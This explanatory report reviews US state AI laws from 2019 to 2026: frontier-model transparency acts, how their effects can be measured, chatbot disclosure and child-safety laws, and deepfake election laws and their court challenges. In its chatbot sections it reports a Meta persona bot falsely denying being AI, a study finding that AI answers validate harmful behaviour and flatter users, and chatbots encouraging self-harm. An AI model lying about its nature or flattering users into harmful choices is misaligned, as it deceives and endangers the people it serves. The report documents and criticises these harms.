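# What US state AI laws have taught about regulating frontier systems

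## What a state law can test, and how to read the results

Most AI law in the United States is state law, and Congress has passed no general statute on AI. Since 2019, state legislatures have written rules for chatbots, deepfakes (realistic images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen), and software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Their most recent rules cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315. Governors have vetoed other AI bills, and legislatures have delayed or rewritten several more. Together, these laws and bills amount to several years of policy experiments, though few of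 the legislators planned them that way.

### Why the states make AI law

Federal inaction partly explains why states have passed AI laws. *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes federal agencies applying older statutes to AI while states passed new ones. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found many AI bills in Congress but little movement towards enacting them in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It had tracked 210 state bills for *The State of State AI* (2025). Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, calls the states "regulators of first resort", a role they had already taken on for other technologies where Congress was slow.

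Under the Constitution, states hold the police power. *Police Power* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2006) defines this as a state's inherent authority to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of its citizens. A state therefore needs no special permission to regulate a new product, so long as it respects the Bill of Rights and the constitutional limits on burdening interstate commerce. The federal government has no general police power, so it must rely on specific powers, such as those to tax, spend and regulate interstate commerce.

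States also have consumer protection statutes that predate AI and forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, such as California's Unfair Competition Law. The law firm Benesch points out that officials can use these statutes against misleading AI products without waiting for new legislation, and cites a 2024 Texas investigation into a healthcare company's claims about its generative AI product. These laws apply to AI even in states without an AI statute, so anyone measuring the effect of a new statute has to compare it with what the older laws already covered.

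Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict. Congress can preempt state law explicitly or by implication, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Federal Preemption* (2023).

### The tools

Disclosure, the lightest tool a legislature has, requires a company to publish facts about its product or procedures. US governments have used it at least since the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Reporting is narrower. The company must send particular facts, such as an account of an accident, to a state office by a deadline, and the public may never see them. In an audit, an outside body checks the company's account of itself. Legislators have struggled to pass audit requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared the frontier laws and found that only Illinois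 requires outside evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used it.

These duties need someone who can act on a breach. The usual sanction is a civil penalty, a fine without a criminal conviction. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings in *What is California's AI safety law?* The companies that bear the law's heaviest duties have annual revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest would pay less than 0.2% of its annual revenue for a single violation.

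The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, usually brings the action. New York is an exception among the frontier laws, since its Department of Financial Services does so, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Some statutes on other subjects add a private right of action, which lets injured people sue for themselves. Where only an official can sue, a lack of cases is hard to interpret, because companies may be obeying the law or the office may have too few staff or other priorities. Another possible explanation, raised by the legal publication Lawfare, is that state regulators lack the technical knowledge to tell a risky AI product from one that is merely new.

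### From duty to fewer harms

If a law of this kind reduces harm, it does so in steps. The statute creates a duty, and companies comply with it. Officials, researchers or customers learn something from what the companies file or publish. Companies then change what they do, and fewer people come to harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a framework for evaluating regulation that follows a similar order. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes it as collecting data on inputs, outputs and outcomes before examining what caused the outcomes.

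| Link | Evidence it needs | When that evidence can first exist |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | A legal text, and a list of the companies and products it covers | As soon as a bill has a text, even if a veto follows |
| Compliance | Filings and published documents, checked against what companies actually do | After the law takes effect; partly before, if companies prepare |
| Information gained | Something that officials or outsiders learned and had not known | After the first filings, if anyone reads them |
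| Changed conduct | A decision that a company would otherwise have made differently, such as an extra test or a postponed release | Months or years later |
| Fewer harms | The rate of harm under the law, and a credible estimate of the rate without it | Years later for common harms; perhaps never for rare disasters |

Even working out which models a law covers can be hard. Brookings wrote that no existing model met SB 53's computing threshold. CSIS, using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three that did: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Neither count changes what the statute requires, but researchers who don't know which models are covered will struggle to determine how many comply.

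At the second link, a published document proves little more than that it was published. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the California law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates stronger rules, but its objection about evidence is fair, because without verification outsiders can't tell compliance on paper from compliance in practice.

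Research on older disclosure laws bears mostly on the two middle links. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes an "action cycle" in which people must see and understand the information and use it in their choices, and the company must notice and respond in a way that serves the policy's goal. Many laws fail somewhere in that cycle. For instance, hospitals that had to disclose some aspects of patient safety had reason to neglect the aspects they did not disclose, or to turn away high-risk patients. But some chemical companies cut toxic pollution once they had to disclose it, before the press or public had reacted.

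The California Law Review article *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* is less hopeful. In its case studies of environmental rules, disclosure often failed to change behavior, and neither persuasion nor market pressure drove the changes that did occur. The most promising rules attached legal consequences to the information. Frontier AI is very different from pollution, and market pressure is probably even weaker there because few customers will ever read a safety document. These findings give some reason to expect more from a published safety plan that the state can enforce against the company than from one that only informs readers.

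A vetoed bill reaches only the first row of the table. It can show how legislators would define a duty, who objects, and how much weaker the next bill is. For example, SB 1047, the frontier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, included a shutdown requirement. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan include one. But no company had to comply with SB 1047, so forecasts of its costs and benefits were never tested.

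A delayed law can test part of the second row, because companies may hire staff and draft documents before it takes effect. But little preparation is weak evidence, because a company that expects repeal or another postponement has good reason to wait. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Until then, only California's can provide evidence of how companies behave under a frontier duty in force.

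### Why a year without a catastrophe proves little

The frontier laws are meant to prevent disasters, which in SB 53 are events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Such a law can't be judged by whether a disaster happens, as the arithmetic shows.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is p, the same every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of n years in a row without one is then (1 − p)^n. Now ask how large p could be before a clean record became surprising, taking "surprising" to mean a chance of 5% or less. That value is the 95% upper bound on p, and it is the solution of

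(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After one clean year (n = 1), the bound is 95%. After ten, it is still about 26%. It falls below 10% after 29 clean years and below 1% after 299.

Doctors have long faced the same problem with complications that have not yet happened. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to remember a shortcut, 3/n, when they read of a complication rate of zero. The shortcut holds only for n above 30. For a single year it would give a risk of 300%, so short records need the exact formula.

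The upper bound means only that one year without a catastrophe cannot rule out an annual risk as high as 95%. It is not a best estimate of that risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on events that have not yet occurred, warns that upper bounds adopted out of caution can backfire when people use them to make decisions, and recommends combining the record with everything else that is known. Most people would put the annual risk far below 95%, but they would base that on what they know about models and attackers, because a single year without a catastrophe adds very little evidence.

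Several years without a catastrophe do little to distinguish a good law from a useless one. Suppose a law halves the annual risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The probability of ten years without one would be about 90%, compared with 82% if the law had no effect. Real laws are harder to assess because AI systems change quickly, so the annual risk will not stay constant for a decade.

Evaluators can instead study events that happen more often. Deceptive chatbots and sexual deepfakes have many victims, so researchers could in principle measure whether laws against them reduce harm. For catastrophic risk, the closest substitutes are smaller incidents and near misses, which is one argument for mandatory incident reporting. These counts also need careful interpretation, because a rise can mean more accidents or more honest reporting of the same number.

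### What else could explain a change

If a developer starts publishing its safety tests in the month a state law takes effect, the law might be the reason, but there are at least three other possible reasons.

The company may have been moving that way already. Leading developers signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Brookings observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow. Legislative politics makes the law's effect even harder to isolate, because the bills that pass are a biased sample. CSIS found that the most demanding frontier bills failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. We would expect high compliance with such a law even if the law changed nothing. The law might still matter by holding a company to its practice when competition gives it a reason to stop, but a researcher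 would see that effect only once that happened.

European rules are another possible cause. The European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice call for overlapping safety work from many of the same companies, and the Act's heavier duties begin at a lower computing threshold, 10^25 operations. CSIS describes the state, European and voluntary frameworks as having evolved together, with the same few companies and often the same experts advising on each, so Europe is not an independent test of the same idea. The researcher Rishi Bommasani, for example, helped lead a working group on the European code and was a lead writer of the report that shaped California's approach.

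A state law's effects may also be hard to isolate because companies may apply it outside the state. To test a law in one state, an economist would normally compare that state with a similar one that lacks the law. Brookings expects AI companies to keep a single set of safety practices nationwide, as they did after California's privacy act. If they do, people in Nevada get whatever protection SB 53 provides, so Nevada can't serve as a comparison. Both sides of the political argument accept that state laws can have national reach. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion article, argues in the states' favor that their laws increasingly work as national standards. The James Madison Institute, which favors federal leadership, complained that SB 1047 amounted to "one state dictating terms to 49 others".

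An essay in The Regulatory Review ranks the designs for judging a rule after adoption: randomized experiments first, then statistical studies of observed data, then matched case studies. Nobody will randomize frontier regulation, and Brookings puts the number of companies under SB 53 at five to eight, too few for most statistical studies. Researchers without a comparison group are left with case studies. They can compare a company's documents from before and after the effective date to see whether its practice changed. They can also study duties that only one state imposes, since a developer that first hires an outside auditor when Illinois requires one probably did so because of the law. Internal records and testimony about why a company made a decision would be better evidence than either, but outsiders seldom get them.

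### Whether to regulate before the evidence is in

Because evidence is so scarce, a legislature could reasonably wait for more, but others argue that much of it will not exist until a law compels companies to produce it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request after the SB 1047 veto, recommends "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules such as disclosure and incident reporting that first produce information for later rules. It cites tobacco as a warning, because the suppression of independent research undermined stronger state policy. SB 53 follows this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a source of real-world evidence for federal policy, though Singer was a lead writer of both reports and so is not a neutral judge. On the right, the Heritage Foundation's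 *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* also supports state experiments, arguing that states should test ideas and "learn from failure".

The case against early rules is that they become hard to change. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concede that a premature response risks entrenching ineffective policies. Bommasani and colleagues stress that early design choices persist. They take this as a reason to make good choices soon, but it is equally a reason to worry about making bad ones.

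The 10^26 threshold is a small example. It comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which the federal government has since rescinded, yet it remains the reference point for most state frontier bills. It may still be the best threshold available, but some of the technical assumptions behind it no longer hold. The California report noted that developers have found ways to reach a given level of performance with less computing power, and to improve models by using more of it when the models are run instead of during training. Weil and colleagues found the same tendency in disclosure laws generally, where some improve with age and others decline into "costly and irrelevant disclosure exercises".

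Much of this disagreement depends on how easily a state can discover a mistake and undo it. A duty to publish is easier to reverse than a ban or a required shutdown system, which is a reason to start with disclosure. Discovering a mistake is harder than undoing one, because someone must have decided at the outset what to measure. The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* reports that fewer than half of OECD countries build benchmarks and performance indicators into their rules at the design stage.

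## Chatbot disclosure laws, 2019 to 2026

Chatbots were among the first AI products that states regulated, beginning with disclosure requirements. The early laws were based on the assumption that people can protect themselves once they know they are talking to a machine. But the teenagers whose deaths later prompted legislation apparently did know, and since 2025 states have added rules about how chatbots may behave.

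### California's bot law

California passed SB 1001 in 2018 to stop automated accounts from posing as people in sales and elections, and it took effect on July 1, 2019. Section 17941 of California's Business and Professions Code sets out what a prosecutor would have to prove. Someone must have used a bot to communicate online with a person in California, intending to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The purpose must have been to deceive the person about the content of the message, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot escapes liability. (Labels on political images and video come under separate deepfake laws.)

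The intent requirement leaves many undisclosed bots outside the law. A company that never mentions that its customer service agent is a bot breaks the law only if it meant to deceive customers. A chatbot that poses as a person to befriend someone isn't covered unless a sale or a vote is at stake. Schwartz (2019), writing for trial lawyers just before the law took effect, predicted that they would quickly recognize its "significant limitations".

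SB 1001 also has no private right of action. The law firm Akin Gump wrote that regulators and plaintiffs could still try to use the Unfair Competition Law (*California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, republished by Mondaq). That law lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 per violation, but private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property.

In July 2025, six years after SB 1001 took effect, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) analyzed a bill to strengthen the law and mentioned no case enforcing it. Perfect compliance is an unlikely explanation. The same analysis quotes tests by the magazine WIRED in which a Meta chatbot with the persona of a chef answered "No AI here" when the tester asked whether it was an AI. An ordinary user might call that deceptive, but a prosecutor would have had a weak case because Meta displayed a notice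 under the character's name that AI generated the messages, and the chef was not obviously selling anything.

AB 410 would have removed the intent test. Every bot that could pass for human would have had to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully if asked. State and local prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had amended the bill to "add an express enforcement mechanism", according to its *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). Microsoft supported the bill and the Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but a Senate committee held it on August 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

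### Utah's law and its narrowing

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (SB 149), which took effect in May 2024, had no intent test. Businesses had to disclose that a customer was dealing with generative AI if the customer asked. People in regulated occupations, such as doctors, had to disclose it unprompted. The state's Division of Consumer Protection could impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

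A year later Utah narrowed both duties through SB 226. A business now has to answer a customer's question about AI use only if it is a "clear and unambiguous" request. Regulated professionals must disclose AI use unprompted only in high-risk interactions, such as when an AI system collects sensitive data and gives advice that someone might rely on for a major medical, legal or financial decision. A business faces no penalties under the disclosure rules if its AI identifies itself at the start of the interaction and throughout.

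Also in 2025, Utah passed a stricter law for mental health chatbots, HB 452. It requires them to disclose that they are AI before a user first gets access, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. Legislators had only a year's experience with the original act, so they can't have had much evidence about its effects. They were mostly judging where it matters if a user mistakes a chatbot for a person.

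### Companion chatbots in New York and California

Several states took up chatbot bills in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) identifies Utah, New York, California and Maine. New York's and California's laws cover companion chatbots, which can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it, so it can include general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

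The table compares New York's law and SB 243 with Adam's Law (SB 1119), which California passed in September 2026 to replace SB 243's rules for children.

| | New York, from November 5, 2025 | SB 243, from January 1, 2026 | Adam's Law, mostly from July 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | All users, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Adults, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors always, with a break reminder every three hours | Children, repeated periodically in long sessions |
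| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services | A published protocol that includes crisis referrals | A crisis protocol for children; if a threat is imminent, notice to a parent or a direct route to a crisis line |
| Information for the state | No regular report | Annual reports from July 1, 2027 | Independent audits, the first by January 1, 2029 |
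| Who can sue | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Injured people, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Prosecutors, for up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional; harmed children, for actual damages |

SB 243's extra protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to ask about age. The law also requires break reminders only every three hours, so a child who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening might never see one.

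The suicide provisions are stronger as written. Under SB 243, an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The operator must also publish the details of the protocol. But the statute sets no standard for how often the protocol has to work, and publication alone won't show whether the chatbot follows it in a long conversation.

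The annual reports will be less useful than they might have been. Operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols. The California Legislature's *SB 243* analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that would have also required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself, and to undergo regular outside audits. The final law dropped all three requirements. Without the number of users or of missed cases, the state will struggle to tell whether a rise in referrals reflects more distress, better detection or more users. OpenAI's voluntary data are more informative in one respect, because they estimate that roughly 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania.

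SB 243 is enforced mainly through private lawsuits. The $1,000 minimum for damages matters because a missed notice seldom causes a loss that can be measured in dollars. Plaintiffs must still have suffered an actual injury because of the violation.

Illinois restricted a use of AI rather than requiring disclosure. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI and licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Companies cannot comply simply by disclosing that they use AI, which makes the duty clearer than a disclosure rule, although a general chatbot that comforts a distressed user may be hard to classify.

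### The AB 1064 veto

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering anyone under 18 a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, engaging in sexually explicit interactions, or putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety.

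In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), Newsom called the behavior abhorrent but warned that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. He also argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely. An industry coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association had made a similar objection in more detail. It argued that ordinary weight-loss tips from a chatbot might harm a user with an undisclosed eating disorder, and that the operator would still be liable.

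Supporters could answer that legislators had already narrowed the bill to a short list of the worst conduct. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored it, argued that the harms came from deliberate design choices. The legal standard caused most of the difficulty. Language models can produce almost any text if a user tries hard enough, so few companies could show that theirs was not "foreseeably capable" of a bad answer. A duty to take reasonable precautions would have been much easier to meet.

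The campaign continued after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analysis recounts that Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots in early 2026. They halted it after child safety and civil society groups objected to its content and the process. Legislators then built SB 1119 on the measure's framework. In its letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended, but called it "an important step in the right direction".

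### The September 2026 child-safety laws

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

Much of AB 1064's list returned, but operators must now take "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behavior, so a single bad answer doesn't automatically make a product illegal. The final text, published by GovBuddy as *SB 1119* (2026), adds rules about emotional attachment. Companies must try to stop chatbots talking with children from simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, encouraging reliance for emotional support, or flattering excessively. By default, children are limited to one hour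 per session and two hours per day, and memory of past conversations and push notifications are turned off. Only a parent can change these settings.

The law also removes operators' incentive to avoid learning users' ages. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. Apps can largely rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. For websites, California's proposed regulations would not accept a user's own statement of age as proof. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy both states, which should lower the cost of complying with both laws.

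Legislators weakened SB 1119 over the summer. The version before the Assembly committee in July required annual audits, allowed punitive damages, and gave researchers access to anonymized audit data. It also required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm. The signed law requires audits only every two years and exempts operators with revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032. It drops punitive damages and the researchers' access. Lecher reported that operators would have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the final text lets operators offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead. Operators must try to notify a parent if they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. They must also keep relevant records for at least three years, which could give future plaintiffs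 and investigators much better evidence.

The cost debate produced few numbers. The Chamber of Commerce coalition called the audits burdensome, and the American Innovators Network argued that audits and risk assessments would fall hardest on startups, but the committee's summary of their objections includes no dollar estimate. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analysis projected significant one-time costs for the attorney general to write regulations and major annual costs for a public report on the audits. The final text requires neither the regulations nor the report, so part of the state's savings came from giving up information about the audits.

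TechNet, another industry group, had complained that SB 243 and SB 1119 would impose two sets of notices on the same conversations. The final law solves this by deleting SB 243's rules for minors, but the deletion takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement rules begin on July 1. In between, California will apparently have no AI notice or break reminder specifically for children, though SB 243's suicide protocol and general notice stay in force. The change also removes the $1,000 minimum in damages for breaches of the children's rules. A child who sues under Adam's Law must prove actual harm, and purely emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

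Prosecutors, however, gain a lot because penalties multiply by the number of affected children. A single negligent violation affecting 200 children could cost $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

Adam's Law was one of 13 child-safety bills that Newsom signed that day. Another temporarily bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). A third bars addictive feeds and similar features on social media for users under 16. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged a veto because it expected that bill to cut young people off from social media entirely. A fourth makes large social media platforms liable for carelessly injuring a child, with damages of $5,000 per violation up to $1 million per child, or three times the actual damages if that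 is more (Xinhua, 2026, *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots*). Congress could still preempt all of these laws.

### Does telling people help?

Disclosure can have a large effect when it corrects a mistake that matters to someone's decision. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong et al., 2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When chatbots did not disclose that they were chatbots, they sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When they disclosed it before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%.

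The experiment is close to the commercial case that SB 1001 covers, and it shows that a voluntary rule would fail there because a seller that disclosed its bot would lose most of its sales. It is less clear whether customers gained from disclosure. Some may have avoided a purchase they would have regretted, and others may have turned down a useful product because they disliked bots.

Labels on written arguments seem to have much less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave a third group no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant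 effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

The null result doesn't rule out a small effect, and each participant read only one short text. But participants believed the labels, so missed labels are unlikely to explain the result. Disclosure may matter more on a sales call, where a customer has to decide how far to trust the caller, than in a policy argument, which a reader can judge without caring who wrote it.

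Companion chatbots are different again, because most users already know they aren't talking to a person. The Assembly committee's analysis cites research finding that users often recognize this when they reflect, and still find the relationship meaningful. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024, had formed a romantic attachment to a character on the app Character.AI. According to The New York Times, a message above the chats reminded users that everything characters say is made up. Raine was also using a product that people rarely mistake for a person.

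Laestadius and Campos-Castillo go further in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, arguing that mandatory reminders may hurt the people legislators most want to protect. A lonely user who depends on a chatbot may feel lonelier when reminded that it can't share their life. They warn that, in the worst case, a user in crisis might come to see death as a way of joining the chatbot. They base their argument on earlier research and did not test reminders themselves. That research includes a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts about the companion app Replika, which found users harmed by emotional dependence on it. Such posts can show that this distress exists, but not how common it is or whether a reminder would make it worse.

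The argument for reminders is that interrupting users can help even when the reminder tells them nothing new. Supporting AB 410, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy wrote that disclosure "aims to interrupt the immersion of user interactions". An interruption could plausibly help a teenager who has lost track of time, even if the worry about users in crisis is also justified. Operators could test the effects of reminders by randomly varying their timing and wording and comparing what users do next. Neither New York's law nor SB 243 requires anyone to run such a test or publish the results.

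Other evidence suggests that a chatbot's answers matter more than the disclosure notice above them. The committee's analysis cites a 2026 study in Science that found AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did. Even one conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to repair a personal conflict. Adam's Law at least targets flattery, although courts will find it hard to define what counts as "excessive".

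### Lawsuits, statutes and what changed the companies

Most of the legal pressure on chatbot companies has come from older law. Setzer's mother sued Character.AI's developer in 2024, and in May 2025 a federal judge rejected the company's free-speech defense and let the case go ahead as a product liability claim. The case has since settled. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Neither case could rest on SB 243, which took effect after both deaths. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about harmful and flattering outputs, and asked for outside audits and public incident logs. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over a campus shooting.

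The Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis discusses these disputes at length and cites no case under SB 243. TechNet used the same lack of evidence to argue against a second law, correctly saying there was "no empirical record" of whether the first was working. Legislators replaced SB 243's rules for children after eight months, before operators had filed any annual reports. They judged the risk to children serious enough to act without that evidence, which is defensible, but it means nobody will learn what the original rules achieved.

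The companies did change their products during this period, and the dates help explain why. OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts on September 2, 2025, a week after news of the Raine suit and six weeks before Newsom signed SB 243. Meta announced parental controls for its chatbots on October 17, four days after the signing. Character.AI said on October 29 that it would bar users under 18.

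The committee attributes such steps to lawsuits and growing concern about children. The timing of OpenAI's announcement strongly supports that. The other two announcements are harder to attribute to a single cause, since both companies knew that SB 243 was coming and that New York's law was about to take effect. But neither statute required parental controls, let alone a ban on minors. A company that only wanted to comply could have added a notice, a reminder and a crisis protocol. The threat of large damages and bad publicity better explains why the companies went so much further.

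Companies also influenced the law. OpenAI introduced parental alerts and memory controls in response to the Raine case, before they became part of Adam's Law. Crediting the law with every difference between chatbots before and after July 2027 would overstate its effect, because some companies had already offered these features for almost two years. Three-hour reminders and published suicide protocols are more likely to be effects of the 2025 laws, because those laws specified them and companies had less reason to adopt them in that exact form on their own.

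Public enforcement could still add to this. In late 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). In an interview carried by The Standard (2026), Bonta called chatbots that tell young people how to commit suicide "unacceptable". But the enforcement step described in the interview was a cease-and-desist letter to Elon Musk's company xAI about sexual images, and did not involve a chatbot disclosure law.

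## Deepfake laws, 2019 to 2026

States have passed three kinds of deepfake law. Election laws restrict fake images, audio and video of candidates, or require labels on them. Intimate-image laws ban sexual fakes of real people made without their consent. Provenance laws make AI companies mark what their tools produce, so that others can tell where it came from. Texas and California passed the first election deepfake laws in 2019. By January 2026 more than half of the states had one, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in The Washington Times (2026).

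Election deepfake laws have produced more court rulings than data on their effects. Federal judges blocked California's and Hawaii's laws, which taught those states a good deal about First Amendment limits but left them with very little evidence on whether the laws protected voters. The table shows the status of the main cases.

| Law | Whom it binds | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 (elections) | Large online platforms | Blocked in August 2025 because federal law shields platforms; California has appealed |
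| California AB 2839 (elections) | People who distribute election fakes | Held unconstitutional in August 2025; the state may not enforce it against the people who sued |
| Hawaii Act 191 (elections) | People who distribute election fakes | Held unconstitutional in January 2026; permanently blocked |
| Minnesota's 2023 election law | People who share election fakes | Not blocked; no ruling on whether it is constitutional as of August 2026 |
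| Minnesota's 2026 nudification law | Companies whose AI tools make fake nudes | In force since August 2026; a judge refused to block it while the case continues |

### California's two election laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI copy of her voice boasts of being "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled the video a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without that label. Governor Newsom said such a video should be illegal, and on September 17 he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

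AB 2839 barred anyone from knowingly and maliciously distributing election material with fake images, audio or video that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The ban covered fakes that showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened and were "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that might undermine confidence in a result. The ban ran for 120 days before an election and in some cases 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Anyone who received a banned fake could sue for damages. Satire was legal only if it carried a disclaimer.

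AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to let users report deceptive election fakes, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label the material within 72 hours if the law covered it. Candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's decision could ask a court to order removal or labeling.

### The federal shield for platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 limits what states can demand of platforms. It protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post, and it overrides inconsistent state law. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in *Kohls v. Bonta* that AB 2655 violated Section 230.

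The platform X, one of the plaintiffs, sets out the court's reasoning in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). A company is immune if it runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher, and someone else supplied the content. Only the second condition was in dispute. Judge John Mendez held that AB 2655 met it because publishers take content down and adding a label is much like editing. The reporting duty depended on the removal and labeling duties, so he struck down the whole law. He did not have to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

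California argues on appeal that the law leaves platforms no editorial choice, since they must remove or label whatever the statute covers, and so doesn't treat them as publishers. It adds that platforms need not search for fakes on their own and would be liable only for disobeying a statute. The argument about choice seems weak, because if it succeeded, a state could escape Section 230 by making its orders absolute. The law would also require more judgment than California suggests, because a platform would have to decide within three days whether a video is satire and whether it might lose a candidate votes. When the judge asked California's lawyers whether the related law covered the Harris video, they took no position.

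X Corp. also points out that a platform could be sued for leaving a fake up but not for taking a genuine video down. X has an obvious interest in the outcome, but Judge Mendez agreed that platforms would remove too much to stay safe. They would also have had a lot to check, because by his count the law covered at least 866 candidates in the 2026 election cycle.

The injunction protects X and the video platform Rumble, and California agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against other services that Section 230 covers. The state asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the ruling. Both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, but the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute listed no decision as of August.

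### Why a ban on deceptive political speech failed

AB 2839 did not depend on platforms, so Section 230 did not block most of it. But in August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) that the law failed strict scrutiny, the hardest test in First Amendment law. Under that test, a state that restricts speech because of its content must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do.

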